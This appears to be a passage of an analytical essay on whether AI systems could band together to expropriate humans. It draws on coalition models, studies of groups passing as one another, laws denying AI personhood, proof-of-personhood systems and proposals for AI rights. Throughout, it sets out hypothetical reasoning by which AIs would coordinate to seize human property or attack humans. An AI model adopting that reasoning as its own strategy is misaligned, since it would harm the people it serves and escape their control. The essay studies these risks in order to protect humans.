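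Filan thought exactly one remaining leap was as unlikely as none. One leap would be the worst case for humans, because the AIs that made it would be far ahead of humans and have nobody ahead of them. Assadi pointed out that the AIs that missed it could still be useful for other work. As long as the strongest AIs needed that work, the weaker ones would have reason to defend humans.

### Reading each other's minds

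The most dangerous version of this skill may be checking what another mind intends. If Anyone Builds It argues that AIs might rely on inspecting each other and on building AIs jointly, and that humans could take part in neither. Humans couldn't design a trustworthy mind to propose as a joint representative, or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. It says there may be a natural cluster of minds skilled enough to reject swindlers, but that humans are extremely unlikely to belong to it.

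That would give AIs a line between minds that swindlers can fool and minds that they can't. Uploads would fall on the human side unless somebody improved them, since they would have all of a brain's limits. Many AIs might fall there too. An old model may be unable to read its successors even if they can easily read it. If a newer AI offered it a treaty with a hidden trap, it couldn't find the trap any more than Nora could.

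Assadi makes a similar point about "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. Such a bot could contain hidden back doors, and a weaker party might lack the skill to design it or inspect it properly. Assadi is also unsure that AIs gain much over humans by sharing their weights, since researchers can scan human brains too and both are hard to understand. But this comparison understates AIs' advantage, because an AI can hand over an exact copy of itself for others to test a million times, and no brain scan allows that yet.

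An old model could hire a newer one to check treaties, but it would have to trust the newer one. If it had found an honest inspector before it fell behind, it could stay inside the line, and so could Nora if she had found one. The ability to inspect minds therefore doesn't separate humans from AIs as neatly as *If Anyone Builds It* implies. That ability would harm humans more by letting AIs make promises they couldn't break.

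### When robbers can trust one another

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, model regimes in which no law binds the powerful and nobody can make such promises. Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that rulers of these regimes have to worry about palace coups and the breakdown of the coalition that supports them. AIs with nobody above them would be in a similar position.

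Each member of the model's society has some power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else. Outcasts lose their wealth and power, and the survivors divide everything in proportion to their power. The survivors can then expel one another in the same way.

A coalition lasts only if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself able to last. This sounds circular, but the smallest groups provide a starting point:

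- One member alone always lasts.
- Two members with unequal power don't last, because the stronger has more than half and expels the weaker.
- Two members with equal power do last, because neither has more than half.

Suppose a group consists of a human with power 2 and two AIs with power 3 and 4, called AI 3 and AI 4. Expelling a member takes more than half of the total power of 9, so nobody can do it alone. AI 3 and AI 4 together have 7, which is enough to expel the human. But AI 4 would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and could expel AI 3. AI 3 foresees this, so it refuses. In each of the other two pairs, the weaker member refuses for the same reason. All three therefore stay, and the human is safe even though neither AI cares about her.

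Now suppose the human has only 0.5 and three AIs have 3, 4 and 5. The AIs have 12 of the total 12.5. After expelling the human, any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would refuse because it would be expelled next. The three AIs can therefore last without the human, so they expel her.

An unclear line can change this result, even with the same numbers, if AI 5 began as an upload and the other AIs class it with the human. Only AI 3 and AI 4 would then share the proceeds. Together they have 7 of the 12.5, which is enough to expel the others, but AI 4 would expel AI 3 next. AI 3 therefore has reason to refuse, and AI 4 is too weak to act alone, so the human keeps her property.

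The human is safe here only if the AIs can't agree to spare AI 5. If they can, they are back in the previous case and all three gain. For instance, AI 3's share rises from 24 to 25 percent. Three AIs could state such an agreement in one sentence. Trillions of AIs would need a longer list of exceptions, which computers are well suited to keeping.

The AIs would also have to be confident that everyone would follow the agreement during the robbery. Let *p* be the chance that enough AIs treat AI 5 as human after all, in which case AI 3 soon loses everything. AI 3 gains by joining only if (1 − *p*) × 25 is more than 24, so it refuses if *p* is above 4 percent. This matches the earlier threshold, since the human holds 4 percent of the power. This danger exists only during the robbery. Once the human is gone and AI 5 is securely part of the group, AI 4 can't persuade AI 3 to turn on AI 5, because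 AI 3 would be next.

In the model, humans who have lost their power have little protection. In the first case, the human needs a power of at least 1, an eighth of the total. With less, AI 4 alone has more than half of the total and expels the other two. A human with no power is never safe, however many AIs there are, because some group of AIs could win and last without her. Human-owned shares and land count as power here only while somebody would obey or defend their owners.

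The same arithmetic applies to the promise to spare uploads and hybrids. Suppose the uploads act together with a power of 0.5, alongside a human with 0.5 and three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The AIs can last without the human or the uploads, so they have no reason to stop after expropriating the human. The uploads can foresee this and would object, but they are too weak to prevent it. Suppose instead that the uploads have a power of 2, the human has 0.5 and there are only two AIs, with powers of 3 and 4. The uploads and the two AIs can now last together, so they expel the human. The uploads would profit from this, so they would have no reason to object unless they cared about the human for her own sake.

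Small changes in power can reverse these results. If AI 4's power in the first case rose above 5, it could expel everyone else. AIs might grow this much in months, so nobody could rely for long on a balance that happened to protect them.

Binding promises would weaken this protection even more. If AI 4 could prove to AI 3 that it would never turn on AI 3, they could expel the human in the first case, raising AI 3's share from 33 percent to 43 percent. They could also rob both the human and AI 5 in the third case. Reliable mind-reading would therefore remove the protection even if nobody could say where the line between humans and AIs fell. Partial mind-reading might not, because AI 3 could lose everything it owns if AI 4 were lying.

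### Who could pass as an AI

A group whose members trust one another completely can still find it unprofitable to expropriate others if enough of the victims pass as members. Caselli and Coleman show how much this depends on the difficulty of passing.

In the basic model, a stronger group can seize a resource that everyone now shares. Suppose the group is 40 percent of the population, and each person earns 20 a year from work and receives another 10 from the resource, for a total of 30. Seizing the resource destroys 5 percent of all income. Afterwards, losers pass as winners as long as a winner's share of the resource is worth more than the cost of passing, and each newcomer makes the shares smaller.

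| Yearly cost of passing | Winners, as a share of the population | Income of each original winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 28.5 |
| 11 | 91% | 29.5 |
| 15 | 67% | 33.3 |
| 25 or more | 40% | 42.8 |

The stronger group had 30 to begin with, so it attacks only if passing costs more than about 11.6. Below that, robbery would leave the group worse off because too many people would share the proceeds. This holds even if nobody fights back or fears being next.

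Biological humans would find it hard to pass as AIs. A person can learn a language or change a surname to pass as a member of another human group. Even so, simple tests have been effective between humans, with terrible results. In 1937, Dominican killers identified Haitians by how they pronounced the Spanish word for parsley. AIs could set tests that no unaided brain would pass, such as answering a thousand questions in a second.

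Passing as a member of another group can be surprisingly easy when people judge by appearance. Caselli and Coleman describe an experiment in which Ugandans looked at pictures of strangers and guessed their ethnic group. Members of the largest group recognised about 70 percent of their fellow members and mistook about 20 percent of outsiders for members. AIs with similar error rates would mistakenly rob about 30 percent of their fellow AIs, so none would want to take part in the expropriation. But AIs could probably make far fewer mistakes by examining code, hardware and accounts.

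Nora could pass off her money as an AI's more easily than she could pass as an AI herself. Her AI assistant could answer the thousand questions for her and claim that her savings were its own. She would then have to pay whatever the assistant charged to keep quiet. If only one AI could hide her money, it might demand nearly all of it, since she would otherwise lose everything. If many AIs competed to hide it, the price could be low. She would also need the assistant to keep paying her, and no court would force it to.

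If Nora hid her savings, she would only be keeping what she already had. The AIs would get less from the robbery, but they wouldn't have to give her part of anyone else's property, so she wouldn't dilute their shares as newcomers do in Caselli and Coleman's model. The protection is weaker than in the table, where one person who passes takes a share of everything.

Uploading would disguise Nora herself, and an upload could ask for a job and a share like any other AI. But very few people could afford to pass as AIs this way, since running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour by the earlier estimate. An AI that inspected an upload could also easily recognise its origin, because it would have the structure of a human brain. Mei might pass more easily while her implant spoke for her, but not if the AIs checked for a body.

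Expropriators can also change the line once people learn to cross it. Caselli and Coleman quote the political scientist Donald Horowitz on seventeenth-century North America, where the English at first called themselves Christians and called enslaved Africans heathens. Some slaves became Christians, and conversion might have become a way out of slavery. After about 1680 the English spoke of whites and blacks instead, a line that nobody could cross by changing faith.

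AIs could make the same kind of change. They might first seize property held in humans' names, only to find that humans have moved their savings into AIs' names. They could then look for money that ends up paying for food, medicine or heated bedrooms, because a living body is the hardest human trait to give up. An AI watching this might conclude that the line could move again and that it could be next, or it might notice, as white Virginians could, that each new line was further from it than the last, and feel safer.

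Caselli and Coleman conclude that policies that blur the distinction between groups would reduce conflict, and they suggest tax breaks for interracial couples. They admit that nobody has the data to test their theory fully, which would require measuring how easily people pass between groups in many countries. The closest evidence they cite is that divisions between language groups that separated long ago predict conflict, while divisions between groups that separated recently don't. This may be because distant languages are harder to learn well enough to pass as a member of the other group, but their speakers may also differ in other ways that cause conflict.

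In their account of immigration to the United States, Irish, Italian and Polish immigrants faced discrimination when they arrived, but their children or grandchildren could have passed as members of the "Anglo" majority if the discrimination had continued. On this account, the majority stopped discriminating because it would have been too hard to keep them out. Nora's grandchildren will speak the AIs' languages from birth, but AIs could still tell them apart by their human bodies.

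## Whether law and identity checks are making the line sharper

Human bodies will distinguish people from AIs whatever anyone decides, but much of the rest of the line depends on choices. Legislators choose whether one property law covers both groups, and companies choose whether to label every account as human or AI. Grace warned against separate laws for humans and robots, advised against separate systems like those of foreign nations, and thought people could get this right from the start.

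American legislators and identity companies have mostly sharpened the line between humans and AIs in 2025 and 2026. They want to stop companies from blaming software for accidents and to stop software from posing as people, which has little to do with expropriation.

### Laws that deny AIs personhood

Kalantry's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) identifies Idaho's 2022 law as the first in America against AI personhood. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in its House and 26 to 6 in its Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

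The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had adopted almost no AI rules and that the sponsor hoped to bring some of his ideas back. Ohio's bill had not left committee by March, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. In September a Kentucky Democrat announced another bill, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

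The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts and other public bodies from recognising personhood in AI, rivers, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* has the same list, as do bills in Washington and South Carolina. Washington's sponsor was reacting to voters in the city of Everett, who had given a river legal rights. These measures put AI on the other side of the legal line from humans, though hardly anyone debated AI itself.

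Sponsors who did have AI in mind mostly worried about responsibility. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop anyone using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots that appeared on election ballots. Kalantry studied the legislative record in Idaho and Utah, questioned legislators, and found that they treat human genes as the test of a person. Both states also recognise corporations as legal persons, even though corporations have no genes.

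These laws change little for today's AIs, since no court has granted any of them personhood. They would matter more to people like Ruth and Mei, whom the legislators don't seem to have considered.

| | Utah's law | Tennessee's law | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's upload | Probably not a person, unless a court decides she still belongs to *Homo sapiens* | Not a person, because she is a software program | Not a person, because she is software with humanlike thinking |
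| Mei, when AI does 99 percent of her thinking | A person | A person with a machine in her head | A person who uses an AI |
| Nora's AI trustee | Not a person | Not a person | Not a person, and unable to hold title |

The Ohio General Assembly's definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions by computation, which includes brain emulations. Ohio would no longer recognise Ruth as a spouse if she were married, and whoever ran her software could claim her house.

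This undermines one of the better reasons to expect help from uploads, which is that an upload like Ruth shares a pension fund with biological humans. In Tennessee, being scanned would probably end her claim on the fund. She would then have more to gain from siding with AIs that wanted to change the law, or from helping them overthrow it.

An AI might still control wealth in Utah or Idaho by running a company, but Ohio's bill would bar AIs from serving as officers, directors or managers.

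None of the laws has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year limit, so that legislators would have to reconsider them as the science of AI minds develops. A limit would also give legislators a chance to reconsider the line between humans and AIs while humans still had the power to move it.

### Duties to disclose that one is an AI

Disclosure laws bring the distinction between humans and AIs into ordinary conversation. Utah has required companies to disclose generative AI to consumers since 2024, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Utah*. California requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI when a reasonable person might take them for human, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement. Tennessee has a narrower rule, in force since July 2026, that bars companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026).

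These rules help humans identify which speakers are AIs. An AI planning to expropriate humans would learn very little from them, because it already knows that it is an AI and can usually work out whether its customers are human. The rules could still affect how AIs behave through habit. In Chen's experiments, an arbitrary group name was enough to make many models favour their own group, so it may be unwise to have every AI begin millions of conversations a day by saying that it is an AI. But the fairness towards humans that Wang and colleagues observed suggests that developers can train a model to know the difference between humans and AIs without acting on it.

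### How a phone proves that its owner is human

Websites used to keep out bots by asking visitors to read distorted letters. AIs can now pass such tests, and one AI can open a million accounts. Proof-of-personhood systems instead rely on the human body, which AIs lack, and give each person only one credential.

The best-known system belongs to World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. In outline, it works like this:

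1. A person looks into an Orb, a spherical camera that checks for a live human and photographs both irises.
2. Software converts the patterns in the irises into a long code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. This stops anyone from enrolling twice.
3. The person's phone creates a secret key, and World adds a matching entry to a public list. The entry contains no name.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics showing that the phone holds the key to one of the entries, without revealing which one.
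5. The phone also sends a number that is unique to that person on that website. If she tries to open a second account there, the same number appears again. Another website would receive a different number, so the two sites can't use it to find out that they share a customer.

World splits each iris code into encrypted fragments and gives them to separate organisations, so that no organisation has the whole code. The system doesn't require a person's name, address or bank balance.

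By spring 2025 World had verified about 12 million people, or roughly one human in 700. Proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*), but the project is trying to spread. In July 2026 it raised $52 million to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In September it released free software that lets other developers build zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps, for example to check a customer's age (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

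AI agents are getting credentials too. An agent identifier is a label that an AI presents to those it deals with. A simple one might prove that the agent acts for a verified human, so a ticket seller could serve it and still limit each human to two seats. A fuller one might also name the model, its developer and whoever must pay for any damage. World's October 2026 product for banks combines live checks of customers with checks on their AI agents, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

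### Whether a register of humans is a list of whom to rob

World's public list would be almost useless for expropriation because it doesn't record names or property. An AI that copied the whole list could not use it to find Nora's house. If AIs reassembled her iris code, they could recognise her in front of a camera, but they could already see that she was human without the code.

A credential that proves someone is human becomes dangerous when it is linked to what she owns. Her bank already knows her name and balance. If it also checks that she is human and keeps the result, its records will show which accounts belong to humans, and an expropriator could use them to choose targets. The credential's cryptography doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the identity of the person using it, and the expropriator only needs to know that the account's owner is human.

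Still, closing World would hide hardly anyone, because other records could identify people nearly as well. India's Aadhaar scheme holds names, addresses, fingerprints and iris scans for more than a billion people, and many have linked it to their bank accounts. Passport offices and tax authorities in other countries have their own lists.

Agent identifiers could help robbers more, since AIs would most want to know that nobody will rob them by mistake. AIs that misjudged one another as often as the Ugandans do in Caselli and Coleman's example would refuse to take part in the robbery. If identifiers cut the error rate to one in ten thousand, mistakes would no longer deter them.

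If humans were being expropriated, every AI would willingly show its identifier, but no human would volunteer proof of being human. Robbers could therefore use a register of AIs to identify whom to spare, and might find it more useful than a register of humans. If the register also recorded which agents work for humans, they could distinguish Nora's fund from the trustee's own savings without opening the trustee's accounts.

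If humans declined to build such a register, the first expropriation would be harder to organise, but probably not for long, because AIs might build their own.

An Orb could sort borderline beings with little difficulty because it checks their eyes and not their minds. Mei would get a credential whether AI did 1 percent or 99 percent of her thinking. Ruth's upload couldn't enroll because it has no eyes. If Ruth had enrolled before her brain was scanned, the upload and its thousand copies might all still have her secret key, but a website that allowed one account per person would admit only one of them, and a bank that required a live face would reject them all. An AI trustee could gain access only as Nora's agent. These results are little help in deciding who deserves to count as human, but every Orb would produce the same ones, and a dividing line needs that consistency.

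### Giving AIs rights instead

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite of the state bans. It proposes giving AIs that can pursue long-term goals the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries, as corporations already can. The argument starts from a simple game between humans and AIs that want different things.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
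|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. Humans would lose something every time they honoured it, so AIs would expect them to violate it.

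Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce, and both parties gain from them. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides do better by keeping the peace.

The payoffs are invented, but with them the argument works only if AIs expect trading to last for more than about 1,667 rounds on average, or roughly four and a half years at one trade a day. AIs would attack at once if they expected human labour to become worthless sooner and humans had nothing else to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails when humans have nothing left to offer, though they think that point may be a long way off.

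Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, trade seems to have made people less willing to fight even though the groups remained clearly distinct. This is encouraging for humans if the line between them and AIs can't be blurred.

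Assadi fears that denying AIs rights could lead them to unite against humans like slaves in revolt, which would make the line between humans and AIs more dangerous. A personhood ban gives a trading program, a robot and Ruth the same legal status and the same complaint, even if they have nothing else in common.

The comparison with slaves could easily mislead, because slaves had suffered and hated their owners, while an AI may not mind being property. But under a ban, even an AI that resents nothing has no savings to lose. The bans may therefore do more harm by keeping AIs poor than by making the line between humans and AIs clearer.

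However, Salib and Goldstein would treat AIs differently from humans, denying them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. They also suggest making AIs record how they use computing power and hand over copies of their weights. Grace warned against separate laws like these, and enforcing them would probably require a register of AIs. Giving AIs property makes the fear of being next possible, but it doesn't make anyone harder to classify as human or AI.

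### The objections to AI rights

An obvious objection is that AIs with property rights would soon own nearly everything. Suppose they begin with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while human wealth grows by 5 percent. Without robbing anyone, they would own more than half of all wealth after 35 years and about 95 percent after 57. Humans would by then be about 16 times richer than at the start. Their small share would make them a much less tempting target, but they would also have lost most of their influence over what happened next.

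Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to weak AIs, which humans can control anyway, or to extremely powerful ones, which would lose almost nothing by attacking. Rights matter for AIs in between, which would otherwise have strong reasons to attack soon. Such an AI might use its new wealth to become extremely powerful and then attack, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid this kind of self-improvement and fine AIs heavily for it. That seems reasonable for as long as humans can collect the fines.

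Rights for AIs could also help humans avoid paying for harm. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes how an owner could divide a business among thousands of AI entities, which cost almost nothing to create, and leave each with too little money to pay its debts. Nora could scatter her savings in the same way, so that robbers would struggle to find them. Any law that stopped dishonest owners from doing this would also make her easier to find.

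*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) objects on more basic grounds. It argues that only a certain kind of consciousness can justify humanlike rights, that current AIs are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind. But Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on consciousness, since corporations can own property without being conscious. The risk of losing control, which Hoel and Aguirre also raise, is a stronger objection.

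Some rights seem to need a clear line around humans. If every AI could vote, whoever made the most copies would win the election. But voting and property can have different rules. Salib and Goldstein note that non-citizens in the United States can enforce contracts although they can't vote in federal elections, and that governments seldom ruin them with taxes. A human-only vote is therefore compatible with a property law that mentions neither humans nor AIs, although officials would still need a register of human voters.

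### A line that helps now and could hurt later

The strongest argument for a clear line between humans and AIs is that humans are already losing property to deception. Blurred boundaries wouldn't deter an AI that imitates the voice of a woman's grandson to persuade her to send it money, because it needs no coalition and has no reason to fear being expropriated next. A credential that proves a caller is human could stop it. Refusing the credential would protect her from later expropriation only if AIs then had trouble telling who was human. They probably wouldn't, because they could rely on people's bodies and on existing records such as those of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

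On the other hand, records can outlast the reasons for making them. Rwanda's identity cards survived the colonial government that introduced them. Humans can still decide which records to create, but they may not be able to destroy them once AIs run the computers. Lawmakers can also get some of the benefits of a clear line without drawing one. According to Kalantry, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. This stops companies from blaming their software without settling what an AI is, and many sponsors of the bans wanted to stop companies from doing that.

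Salib and Goldstein mention a case in which uncertainty about who the victims would be spread the damage. The Portuguese Inquisition looked for secret Jews among merchants whose families had converted to Christianity, partly because those merchants were often rich. It seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants who had lent to a prisoner couldn't recover the debt, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. In the earlier formula, doubt about who was a secret Jew increased *d*, the loss from disruption. But the Inquisition lasted for nearly three centuries, perhaps because the merchants bore that loss and the inquisitors didn't. AIs would have more reason than the inquisitors to care about such losses if they owned ships and loans themselves.

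Humans can adopt some kinds of label and reject others. An anonymous proof of personhood is of very little use to anyone trying to expropriate humans until somebody links it to property. Agent identifiers that publicly record whose money an AI manages would be much more useful to them, and a sealed record that a court could open after a fraud would serve most honest purposes. A bank could check that a customer is human when she opens her account and then delete the result. Only her date of birth would then distinguish her from an AI customer in the bank's records.
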